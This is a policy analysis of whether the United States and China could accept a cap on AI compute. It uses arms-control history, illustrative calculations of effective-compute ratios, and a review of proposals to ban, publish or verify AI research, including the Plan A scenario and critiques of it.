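Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce much better defences than anything the Soviets could build. They accepted low limits because Congress would not pay for more. In August 1969 the Senate had split 50–50 over funding the first phase of the American system, and the vice president broke the tie. A treaty could hold the Soviets to roughly what Congress would allow the Pentagon. When Congress later seemed willing to fund four sites, the Pentagon asked for a four-to-one advantage, which the Soviets refused.

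The supporters of research also insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw, so that the United States could use its new technology when it was ready. President Reagan didn't announce his Strategic Defense Initiative until 1983, and the United States didn't withdraw from the treaty until 2002. Unrestricted research kept the option open for 30 years but produced no decisive advantage while the cap was in force. Laird and Packard were right that the United States was ahead in the relevant technologies, but the lead took far longer to become useful than they had hoped.

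### What this implies for unequal limits on compute

A country may accept a lower limit than its rival's if it has advantages that the treaty doesn't restrict. France accepted a small battle fleet because it could build other ships, and the United States accepted fewer launchers because it had better missiles and more bombers. Japan's case in 1922 is weaker evidence, since its leaders cared more about the cost of an arms race and the agreed limits on Pacific bases.

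The advantages then lasted for very different lengths of time. Japan's lead in cruisers lasted until the London treaty capped it, and the American lead in multiple warheads lasted about five years. SALT I also suggests that when such a lead ends, the side with the larger stock gets the full benefit of its size. The Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States, and this advantage counted in full once Soviet missiles also carried multiple warheads.

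Under a freeze at 7 to 1, China would be in the position of the United States in 1972, holding the smaller stock and hoping to use it better. More efficient Chinese methods would narrow the gap in effective compute, but the gap would return to 7 to 1 once American companies adopted the same methods, and China's leading developers publish many of theirs. To keep the gap narrower, China would have to keep finding better methods or keep the ones it has secret. This is a reason to take the compute ratio seriously even if algorithms decide who is ahead in any one year.

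John D. Maurer's first rule for competitive arms control, as NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again* summarises it, is that American negotiators should avoid limiting technologies in which the United States has a decisive advantage. Chips are such a technology, so his rule also counts against any cap that brings the two countries level. But in 1921 the United States offered to limit battleships, although it could have outbuilt every other country, because Congress did not want to pay for an arms race. A lead is worth protecting only if the country is willing to use it, and a government that thought faster AI development might be catastrophic would not be willing to use its lead in chips.

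### Where ships and missiles are a poor guide to AI

Software is much easier to copy than a weapon. A navy that obtained the plans for a better cruiser still needed years to build one, and the Soviets took about five years to follow the Americans with multiple warheads. An AI developer can sometimes use a rival's published method within weeks, and a thief who copies a finished model gets the whole product at once. Leads in uncapped methods should therefore be shorter than the historical cases suggest, unless companies become much better at keeping secrets.

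Governments could also count ships and launchers fairly well. Battleships took years to build in large shipyards, and satellites could photograph missile silos. Negotiators in 1972 capped launchers partly because nobody could see from above how many warheads a missile carried. Chips are harder to count because small clusters are easy to hide, and algorithms are even harder to observe. Japan hid up to 3,000 tons of a cruiser's displacement, but a secret training method or a hidden cluster might bring a larger gain.

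The inputs left uncapped in 1922 also depended less on the capped one than they would under a compute cap. Scrapping a battleship did not stop anyone from designing a submarine, and it released money and shipyards that could go into building one. A limit on total compute would slow research on algorithms, an uncapped input, so the shift into uncapped areas could be slower than it was for navies.

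Finally, AI systems already do part of AI research, whereas a better cruiser did not help to design the next one. A country with slightly better systems could use them to find better methods and extend its lead. The naval and missile treaties offer no parallel, so we can't use them to judge how far this could go under a cap, when the AI systems doing the research would themselves need permitted chips.

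## Combine the estimates and see what the judgment depends on

Under the naval and missile treaties, strength in the uncapped inputs partly made up for a smaller permitted stock. To see whether it could also make up for a smaller permitted stock of chips, we have to combine the estimates for chips, algorithms, researchers, data and electricity in one calculation.

The claim that the free inputs decide how each side judges a cap has five premises:

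1. The cap fixes the compute ratio.
2. Progress then comes from the inputs that the cap leaves free.
3. The two countries differ in those inputs.
4. The differences last, even though methods and people move between the countries.
5. Leaders on both sides notice the differences and give them more weight than the compute ratio.

Only a freeze, or an equal ceiling that both countries have reached, fixes the ratio. Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow immediately, because a fixed ratio can still be large.

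### A balance sheet in logarithms

Taking logarithms turns the formula for effective compute into a sum, which shows how much each item adds to the American lead:

log lead after t years = ln(compute ratio) + ln(efficiency ratio at the start) + t × (ln US growth − ln Chinese growth)

Both ratios divide the American figure by the Chinese one. Growth is the factor by which efficiency rises each year. A log lead of zero means the two countries have equal effective compute, and 0.69 means the United States has twice as much as China.

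Every input in the table is illustrative. The United States starts with a six-month lead in algorithms, its efficiency triples every year, and China's quadruples.

| Item | Illustrative input | Equal caps | Freeze at 7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 to 1, or 7 to 1 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Algorithms at the start | Six months at threefold yearly progress | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| American lead at the start | Sum of the two rows above | 0.55 (1.7 to 1) | 2.50 (12 to 1) |
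| Change per year | US threefold, China fourfold | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Time until China draws level | Starting lead divided by yearly change | 1.9 years | 8.7 years |

When the compute ratio is fixed, it has no effect on the yearly change, so the claim about free inputs is right about which country is gaining. But it can be badly wrong about which country is ahead. Two years into this freeze, the United States would still have 6.8 times as much effective compute, even though China would have been gaining the whole time.

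In this calculation, researchers affect the growth rates, and data can affect both the growth rates and the starting efficiency. Electricity matters only if a shortage keeps chips that the cap allows from running. The next table shows how changing one illustrative input at a time affects the number of years until China draws level.

| Change to one illustrative input | Equal caps | Freeze at 7 to 1 |
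|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| Chinese efficiency grows fivefold a year | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Chinese efficiency grows 3.3-fold a year | 5.8 | 26 |
| Chinese efficiency grows threefold, like America's | Never | Never |
| The American lead in algorithms is a year | 3.8 | 10.6 |
| Better data makes American training twice as efficient | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Power shortages stop American chips a fifth of the time | 1.1 | 7.9 |
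| The freeze is at 5 to 1 | – | 7.5 |
| The freeze is at 12 to 1 | – | 10.5 |

The result is most sensitive to the difference between the two countries' growth rates, which nobody has measured. Estimates for the field as a whole range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and a small error in either country's rate can move the crossing by decades. Uncertainty about the present compute ratio matters much less, since any ratio between 5 to 1 and 12 to 1 puts the crossing within about two years of the central date. The ratio that negotiators write into the cap matters more, because a freeze adds almost seven years compared with an equal ceiling.

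### Could China progress faster with fewer chips?

Assuming that China could quadruple its efficiency in a year is generous under a freeze, because researchers need chips for their experiments. If yearly progress, measured in logarithms, is proportional to research output, China would need 26% more output than the United States to quadruple its efficiency while America triples its own. In the formula that Whitfill and Wu use for research output, σ measures how easily researchers can replace compute. The table shows how many equally good researchers China would need to produce the extra output, if compute and researchers start out equally important.

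| σ | Chinese researchers per American one, equal caps | Freeze at 7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 0.61 | 1.7 | No number is enough |

When σ is 0.61, even an unlimited supply of researchers would leave China with 42% of American output, because it would have too few chips to test their ideas. China trains nearly twice as many science and engineering doctorates as the United States, though in 2022 it still had only two thirds as many top researchers. An advantage of 1.5 to 1.7 under equal caps is therefore imaginable, but an advantage of 11 is not. AI agents that do research wouldn't close the gap either, since they also run on the permitted chips.

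If both countries had the same number of researchers and σ were 1, Chinese research under the freeze would improve efficiency only about 1.5-fold a year. The American lead would double in the first year, from 12:1 to 24:1. So the premise that uncapped inputs drive progress under a cap is true, but under a freeze the compute ratio partly determines how fast they can drive it.

### What copying does to the forecast

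Neither the 8.7 years nor the doubling accounts for copying. Suppose China always has the methods that the United States had six months earlier. Its efficiency then grows threefold a year, like America's, and the algorithmic part of the log lead stays at 0.55. Under equal caps, the United States keeps a lead of 1.7 to 1 for as long as the cap lasts. Under the freeze, it keeps a lead of 12 to 1, equal to about 2.3 years of progress. China never overtakes the United States in either case, because it only copies methods that the United States already has.

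Faster copying makes the compute ratio more important. Under the freeze, compute accounts for 78% of the log lead with a six-month lag, 91% with a two-month lag, and all of it with instant copying. Someone who thinks methods leak quickly should therefore care a great deal about the ratio in the treaty, which is close to the opposite of the claim under test.

Copying can of course go both ways. Suppose each country finds different improvements and the other obtains them after d years. Once this has gone on for a while, the difference in algorithms settles at:

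log lead in algorithms = d × (difference in the logs of the two discovery rates)

If Chinese discoveries alone would raise efficiency fourfold a year, American ones threefold, and d is six months, China's methods end up about 15% more efficient. That gives China a small lead if both countries' compute is capped at the same level, but if compute is frozen at a 7 to 1 American advantage, the United States permanently keeps a lead of about 6 to 1.

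The evidence suggests that a good deal does spread. Rogelberg (2026) reports Stanford HAI's finding that China has nearly closed the gap in Arena scores, which compare the performance of language models. Brundage and Werner (2025) write in *America First Meets Safety First* that Chinese systems tend to match the best American ones some months later, and that this lag has shrunk. Greater Chinese efficiency could also explain the small gap, but tests of open models show little sign of it.

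The premise that differences last is therefore the weakest of the first four. It holds best for things that are hard to copy, such as experienced research managers or years of recordings from robots.

### Sums and weakest links

Many comparisons of the two countries list the inputs, note who leads in each and form an overall impression, rather than using a formula like this one. The list is often organised as a "weakest link" argument. ARI, for example, argues that without energy the chips can't run, without data the models have nothing to learn from, and without talent nobody can build them. Since China may have the advantage in energy, data and talent, ARI concludes that the United States should try to lead in every input.

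In the state-run Global Times, Li applies the same logic to America, comparing it to a wooden barrel that can hold water only up to its shortest stave. Li calls electricity "Washington's shortest stave" and argues that grid problems keep the United States from fully using its better chips and models.

The weakest-link rule describes electricity and chips well, and it gives a very different answer from adding up advantages. Suppose the United States has 7 units of chips and enough power for 8, while China has 1 unit of chips and enough power for 20. Each country can run only the chips it both has and can power, so the United States leads 7 to 1. Adding the two figures for each country would instead put China ahead, 21 to 15.

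A cap deliberately makes chips the limiting input, so adding more of the others no longer increases AI output. ARI's advice to lead in every input makes sense in an open race, where any of them might run short. Under a strict cap, following it would waste money on power plants. This reasoning applies less to researchers and data, because they can replace some compute.

### An index without its compute score

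Published rankings offer another way to test how much compute matters. The best known, the *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* from Harvard's Belfer Center (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), scores 25 countries on five technologies. A country's AI score is a weighted average of its scores in eight categories, or "pillars", each marked from 0 to 100.

| Pillar | Weight | How they measure it | Leader |
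|---|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Funding for AI | United States |
| Human capital | 20% | AI publications | China |
| Algorithms | 15% | Notable machine-learning models | United States |
| Computing power | 15% | Ranked supercomputers | United States |
| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband | China |
| Accuracy of top models | 10% | Results in head-to-head tests | United States |
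| International role and regulation | 5% in total | Participation in agreements, number of AI laws | Not stated |

The report shows the countries' scores only as bars in a chart, so the weights aren't enough to calculate an exact new total. They do show that dropping the compute pillar could cut the American lead by at most 15 points, and how much of the index each country leads. The next table removes pillars one after another and rescales the remaining weights to 100%.

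| Pillars that count | US leads | China leads | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Without computing power | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| Also without economic resources | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Also without accuracy of top models | 27% | 64% | 9% |

Dropping compute alone leaves the United States ahead in more than half of the index, but dropping funding and accuracy as well puts China in the lead. There are good reasons to drop both. Much of the funding for AI pays for chips, and companies couldn't spend it that way under a cap. Accuracy is a result of the other inputs, so it makes little sense to count it again.

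That result would be striking if the measures were better. The data pillar mostly reflects population, which matters little under a strict cap. The human capital pillar counts publications, which Rosenbach and colleagues call an imperfect measure that captures little about quality or work inside companies. Counting top researchers by workplace instead, a measure on which the United States led in 2022, would raise the American share without computing power from 53% to 76%. They also admit that supercomputer counts are a poor guide to AI compute, and developers need chips to produce notable models. The index therefore can't show who would lead under a cap, though it illustrates how easily a reasonable change of measure can reverse a ranking.

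GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also found it difficult to decide which factors matter more when it built its own framework for comparing countries. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* puts China first and the United States tenth because it measures the use of AI throughout the economy. A government could choose an index to support almost any view of a cap.

### How each side describes the race

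Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) presents a detailed American argument that compute matters most. Anthropic grants that China has world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but considers talent, data and better algorithms irrelevant without enough chips. It thinks the United States could secure a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and unauthorised distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies to sell AI models, so it would benefit from the controls it recommends.

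Better algorithms let a developer manage with fewer chips, so they can substitute for compute, which Anthropic denies. Anthropic is right, though, that they multiply compute, and a method that doubles efficiency in both countries leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Anthropic also points out that developers need compute to discover better methods, and the research formula supports this unless σ is very high.

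Some Americans are less confident about the lead in chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it fragile because of limited grid capacity, permit rules and political opposition to data centres. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls hardware the clearest American advantage but argues that China is gaining in the areas where a change would be hardest to reverse.

Chinese opinion is also divided. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies fear falling further behind for lack of chips. One executive at a large cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic chose these statements to support its case, and executives who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage. Still, Moonshot's reported fear of losing its rented Nvidia chips also suggests that the shortage matters. According to Anthropic, those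 who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who may hope to influence Washington.

Chinese scholars are more optimistic about China's prospects over a longer period. Chow (2026) describes a paper led by Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong, with two co-authors, which finds that the United States dominates advanced chips and infrastructure while China leads in energy and applications. The three think China could break America's dominance in 10 to 20 years. They attribute much of China's progress to cheap open models, which have helped Chinese companies adopt AI faster.

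All of these statements are about an open race, in which more chips, power and data help whoever can get them. They aren't opinions about a cap. A Chinese official who boasts about electricity isn't saying that China would win under a limit on chips, and we can't infer from Anthropic's praise for the American lead in compute what it would think of a treaty that froze that lead.

Public statements about who would win under a cap seem to be rare. The nearest ones from sources close to government are Bessent's refusal to pause and CCTV's demand for equally binding rules. Both concern restraint in general, and neither is based on algorithms, researchers, data or electricity. There is therefore very little direct support for the last of the five premises, that leaders weigh these inputs more heavily than the ratio.

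Governments' actions are perhaps better evidence. Washington restricts chip exports and Beijing restricts foreign travel by leading AI specialists, so each seems to guard an input it expects the other to want. But both governments are again acting in a race without a cap on compute.

### Other reasons to accept or refuse a cap

The simplest alternative explanation is that governments would judge a cap by its ratio. If so, Beijing would reject 7 to 1 and welcome 1 to 1, Washington would do the reverse, and neither would need a view on algorithms. Their positions should change little with the proposed ratio if they cared most about free inputs. Japan's navy fought hard over the difference between 60% and 70% of American tonnage, and Representative Moolenaar wants to tie chip sales to a ratio of ten to one. Both examples suggest that politicians and officers focus on ratios, which are easy to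 explain to the public. In the illustrative calculation, the ratio makes up most of the American lead under a freeze, so they would be right to focus on it.

The ratio in a treaty could also reflect bargaining power from outside AI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that China could disrupt American plans through its control of raw materials, magnets and batteries. According to ARI, China processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023. JPMorganChase thinks dependence on Chinese minerals has already made Washington reluctant to retaliate in trade disputes. If Beijing used this leverage to win a higher ceiling, it might like the cap for reasons unrelated to its researchers or data.

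Fear of cheating could outweigh all of these considerations, and there is more to fear under a stricter cap because the same number of hidden chips gives a larger advantage. Suppose one country hid 660,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's middle estimate for chips smuggled into China. If each country were allowed 5 million, the cheater would have 13% more compute than allowed, equivalent to about six weeks of progress if efficiency triples every year. With a cap of 500,000, it would have 2.3 times the allowed amount, equivalent to about nine months. Brundage and Werner expect the two countries to verify their commitments by tracking compute use. They suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests.

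A government might also care mainly about how capable AI could become under the cap. A lead of 12 to 1 in effective compute might be tolerable if permitted models were too weak to threaten anyone, but a lead of a few months might not be if they could find security flaws in most software. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use the same ability to break into systems before their owners fix them. So a loose cap with a nearly equal ratio could worry both governments more than a strict cap with an unequal one.

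The ratio of effective compute also overstates the difference in what the models can do. Brundage and Werner note that ten times as much compute brings much less than ten times the performance. The size of the shortfall depends on the task, and a small difference in skill can still be decisive when one side attacks a computer network and the other defends it.

Domestic politics may matter as much as any of this. Brundage and Werner argue that Chinese leaders would take extreme measures, perhaps even war, if they came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. They would then care more about whether a cap kept American models below the level they feared than about China's own rate of progress. Li cites research showing that local resistance blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars' worth of American data-centre projects in 2025. A politician from a district that opposes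 such projects might support a cap without thinking about China at all, much as Congress in 1921 wanted to save money on battleships. Investors have reason to oppose a cap. American companies spent an estimated $490 billion on AI in 2025, according to JPMorganChase, and a strict cap could make much of that investment worthless.

Political forecasts in this area have a poor record. In June 2025, according to NBC DFW, the Belfer index's lead author, Eric Rosenbach, said US–China cooperation was very unlikely on anything and in some ways least likely on biotechnology and AI. Two months earlier, Brundage and Werner had argued that Trump's taste for deals might make a narrow agreement possible. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 fit the second view better, though neither limits anyone's compute.

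These explanations can all be true at once. An equal, strict and well-inspected cap would ease several fears and leave the uncapped inputs as the main dispute. Under a freeze at 7 to 1, Beijing would probably object to the ratio long before anyone compared the two countries' researchers.

### How both sides could expect to win, or both to lose

Whether a country gains from a cap depends on what would have happened without it. Anthropic cites a study that finds the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened its controls. Carnegie's doubts about the grid and Li Cheng's forecast point towards a smaller American lead. The table shows how many months of progress a freeze at 7 to 1 would be worth if the ratio of American to Chinese compute would otherwise have risen to 11 to 1 or fallen to 3 to 1. Both ratios are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that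 efficiency triples every year.

| Washington expects | Beijing expects | How Washington sees the freeze | How Beijing sees the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 11 to 1 | Gains 9 months | Gains 5 months |
| 11 to 1 | 3 to 1 | Loses 5 months | Loses 9 months |
| 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 | Loses 5 months | Gains 5 months |
| 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | Gains 9 months | Loses 9 months |

Both governments expect to gain from the freeze, and could sign it, when each is pessimistic about its own prospects in the open race, but both expect to lose when each is optimistic. Anthropic thinks the American lead can grow and Li Cheng thinks it will eventually disappear, so neither government would want a freeze if Washington held Anthropic's view and Beijing held Li Cheng's. If the governments agree about the facts, the freeze always leaves one of them worse off, as the bottom two rows show.

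Anthropic's forecast makes the American objection quite strong. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year in an open race, the rate used in the earlier estimate of Chinese efficiency, a 12-month lead means 15 times as much effective compute and a 24-month lead means 225 times as much. The freeze in the balance sheet would give the United States only 12 times as much. An official who measured the lead in months might still prefer the freeze, because everyone moves more slowly under a cap, so the same 7 to 1 lead in chips equals about nine months in the open race and 21 months under a freeze.

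The two governments may also define winning differently. JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as a bet on having the most capable models and the Chinese strategy as one on spreading cheap, adequate models through the economy. Rhodium Group expects China to become the default supplier of AI for factories and connected machines, especially in poorer countries trying to industrialise. Limiting training runs without restricting the use of models might suit both strategies. The United States would keep the strongest existing models, China would keep selling AI-equipped machines, and each government could tell its public that it had come out ahead.

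Both governments could also expect to lose even if they agreed on every estimate. Suppose the caps are equal, the United States has the same six-month lead in algorithms, and every year American efficiency triples while China's grows between twofold and fivefold. After three years, the United States could lead by 5.8 to 1, or China by 2.7 to 1. If each government planned for its own worst case, both would refuse the cap. After only one year, the range would run from near equality to an American lead of 2.6 to 1. Washington might therefore accept a one-year cap, while Beijing would have to trust that the cap would last long enough for its researchers to catch up.

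## Decide whether to limit or share the other inputs too

If a government refuses a compute cap because it fears what its rival will do with the uncapped inputs, negotiators can extend the deal to those inputs. They could agree to ban some research, to publish it instead, or to keep lowering the compute cap as methods improve. Most proposals focus on algorithms, because better methods can quickly undo a limit on compute.

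The table shows how each choice would affect the American lead in effective compute after two years. It uses the illustrative balance sheet, in which the lead starts at 1.7 to 1 under equal caps and 12 to 1 under a freeze, and American efficiency triples in each year of research.

| What happens to research | Equal caps | Freeze at 7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep it secret, and China's efficiency quadruples every year | about 1 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
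| Both keep it secret and have equally many researchers (σ = 1) | 1.7 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| Both stop it | 1.7 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Both publish everything | 1 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

A ban preserves whatever lead exists when it starts, so it suits the United States under equal caps. Under a freeze it could suit China too, because a chip shortage might otherwise slow Chinese research and let the gap grow to 48 to 1. Publishing helps China in most cases. Beijing would eventually do better by keeping its researchers' work secret only if they were faster than their American counterparts.

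### Banning research

The MIRI draft treaty bans research that would make general AI systems more capable. It also bans research that would make the treaty harder to enforce, such as ways to train one model across many scattered computers. Narrow applications like self-driving cars would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think a compute limit would fail without it. Steady algorithmic progress would eventually make dangerous AI possible on ordinary computers. Progress also comes in jumps, and another might come with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress. Someone could also find an approach other than deep learning that needs few chips.

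Each country would need a way to know that the other had stopped. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures. Eight would help to find or deter secret projects, twelve apply to organisations that declare themselves, five check what registered chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the leading models, so inspectors could interview many of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Lie detectors might add a weak signal, though scientists have not shown that they work reliably for screening.

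**Whistleblowers.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. The asylum offer may do little for informants in China, where the families of some AI executives now need permission to travel abroad.

**Code review.** An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. The inspectors would still need proof that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI.

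Spy agencies could intercept messages and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Scher thinks intelligence and whistleblowers offer the best chance of finding secret projects, and that automated checks would work best on declared companies.

All of these are weaker than counting chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of power in large groups. A new training method may be a few lines of code that a researcher can memorise. About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, so inspectors who find nothing can't be sure they haven't missed something. Political caution also weakens inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

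The most useful measure may be to have inspectors review the training code on every registered cluster. A secret team could discover a method on a few chips, but would want a large cluster to get the full benefit, and if that cluster is registered, inspectors can catch the undeclared method. This relies on chip controls and fails if the team also has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem of all.

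### Freedom, secrecy and automated research

The objection about scientific freedom is serious, and Scher accepts much of it. Governments could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents. A member of the AI Futures Project adds that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Defenders of a ban reply that the United States has long treated nuclear weapon designs as secret by default. That precedent is imperfect because AI research has far more civilian uses.

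Both supporters and opponents of a ban worry about secret programmes. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, since most people and investors obey the law. If progress fell in proportion, a tenth of the effort would raise efficiency by about 12% a year instead of tripling it. A secret programme would then need ten years to match one year of open research. But the cheating country would get all of that progress, so the more law-abiding country would bear most of the risk.

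The strongest objection to a research ban is that research is being automated. Interviews and whistleblowers help verify a ban because research needs people, but AI agents already do a growing share of the work. Once they can do nearly all of it, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. That helps with declared companies but not with a hidden data centre. A ban would therefore be easier to verify if it began before research was fully automated.

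### Publishing research under Plan A

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan is nearly the opposite of a compute cap, because the supply of chips keeps growing under joint supervision while the United States and China hold back dangerous software and publish nearly all their research.

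Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains the main steps. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones, and the planners expect them to find 98.5% of these. Nearly all chips go to data centres that both countries can inspect. The two governments set a shared limit on how capable AI systems may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI roughly matches the most gifted humans, and use those systems to work on safety. The planners think China would agree partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

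The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make much more research public than the papers companies release today. Research data centres would keep a log of their work, and anyone could request code or experimental results. Members of the public could also rent chips there to run their own experiments. The trained models and some of the data would stay inside the data centres.

The planners also considered more secretive versions, and roughly estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under each.

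| Option | Who sees new methods | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site, with edited reports for outsiders | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave the site or send messages out | 14% |
| No large-scale research | Nobody, because there are few new methods | – |

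Even full transparency would leave about a third of progress unshared, because some of it consists of things like large datasets. If publication revealed two thirds of the American advantage in methods, the starting lead in the balance sheet would fall from 1.7 to 1.2 under equal caps and from 12 to 8.4 under a freeze.

The AI Futures Project prefers full transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about leaks. If governments alone saw the research, they would depend on advice from the companies they were trying to regulate. Full transparency would also give companies less reason to race for new methods, because their rivals would get them at once. A METR researcher writing in Planned Obsolescence adds that outside scientists could spot a company breaking the spirit of a vague rule, so regulators wouldn't have to define every edge case in advance.

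The same researcher notes that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project itself expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to object. The United States would lose less if methods already spread quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances soon reach the other country through ordinary diffusion or theft, in which case publication would give away only a few months' advantage.

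It is less clear that governments could hold back software that everyone can read. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic imagines an Indian company whose new training data makes its model slightly smarter in a way that standard tests miss. By the time a small American agency raises the issue, two American companies have copied the technique. The critic doubts that such supervision could slow progress by more than a factor of two. Another commenter reports that one of the planners has accepted that most of the slowdown must come from regulation, not transparency alone.

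### Davidson's objection and his alternative

Tom Davidson, who had commented on a draft of the plan, supports its basic logic but fears that it would strengthen China. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he cites the plan's projected shares of the world's compute:

| | United States | China | Other countries | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |
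| 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 to 1 |

Davidson's claim that China nearly catches up in compute is a little strong, since the United States would still have 1.75 times as much. Other countries would gain 33 of the 45 percentage points the United States gave up, and if many of them were American allies, the balance would shift less than it appears to in the table. The change is still large, because if efficiency triples every year, a 10 to 1 lead in chips equals about 25 months of progress and a 1.75 to 1 lead about six. Publishing algorithms would also remove most of the American advantage in methods.

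If the deal then collapsed, China would start the new race in a much stronger position, and Davidson fears that a Chinese victory could produce a single global dictator. He still calls this objection "far from decisive", because he expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI escaping human control more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

Davidson worries more about the growing stock of chips, which he compares to dry tinder. Compute would grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040 while governments held software back. Anyone who then broke the deal could let AI systems improve themselves much faster than would have been possible without the deal. Davidson uses an estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes this self-improvement five times as fast, so by 2040 it would run about 600 times as fast as in 2030. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry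 tinder* objects that some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available.

Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter cheating. The United States would build its data centres in places like Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in places like Canada. Each country could also disable the other's chips remotely. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres too.

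China would have a particular reason to hesitate. Both countries would keep their pre-deal chips safe in storage, so if they destroyed everything else, the American lead in compute would rise from 1.75 to 1 back to 10 to 1. The United States would know this and might take the Chinese threat less seriously.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, answered part of the critique on a Lawfare podcast in August. He agreed that extra chips would make a collapse more dangerous, but guessed that ten times as much compute speeds up progress by a factor of three, not five. By that estimate, the process would run about 80 times as fast in 2040. He defended the remote switches as a less dangerous way out of a crisis than firing missiles at data centres.

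Kokotajlo didn't directly address the objection about China, but he wants leading AI companies in several countries, because if they were all in one country, its government could take control of them. So the plan aims for part of what Davidson counts as a drawback. Which of them is right depends largely on whether a stronger China would prevent a dangerous concentration of power or create one.

Davidson's alternative is to stop building AI chips and chip factories and let software advance slowly. Governments could add chips later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route, but would find it very hard to destroy chips they already had. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion favours a similar version, "Plan A*", and thinks it could often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

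This alternative has drawbacks. Software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and Davidson thinks large models that reason in readable text are easier to supervise than smaller ones that don't. One reader of Forethought adds that software progress is less predictable, since someone could suddenly find a much better way for AI to learn.

Stopping chip production would also freeze the ratio of US to Chinese chips. That would preserve the balance of power, as Davidson wants, but remove the enforced parity that might persuade China to sign. The two countries would argue over the ratio under either plan, because Plan A requires Washington to give up most of its lead in chips and methods, while a production stop requires Beijing to accept a large and lasting deficit in chips.

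### Lowering the cap as methods improve

Negotiators could leave research alone and reduce the compute limit instead. To hold capability constant, the limit has to fall as fast as efficiency grows:

limit after t years = starting limit ÷ gᵗ

Here g is the yearly growth in efficiency. With a starting limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and threefold growth, the limit after two years is 10²⁴ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

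The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall too. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft allows outside inspected sites would need about five years to reach the original limit. The table shows how quickly that margin disappears.

| Growth in efficiency | Limit after two years (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold a year (threefold progress at half the pace) | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
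| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 10²² | 18 days |

After two years of threefold progress each year, the draft would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to fewer than two to restore the five-year margin. Inspectors would then have to register almost every powerful AI chip in the world. This is the best practical argument for restricting research, because even an imperfect restriction would slow the fall in the limit. Halving the pace of research would make the new limit after two years three times as high as it would otherwise be (first row).

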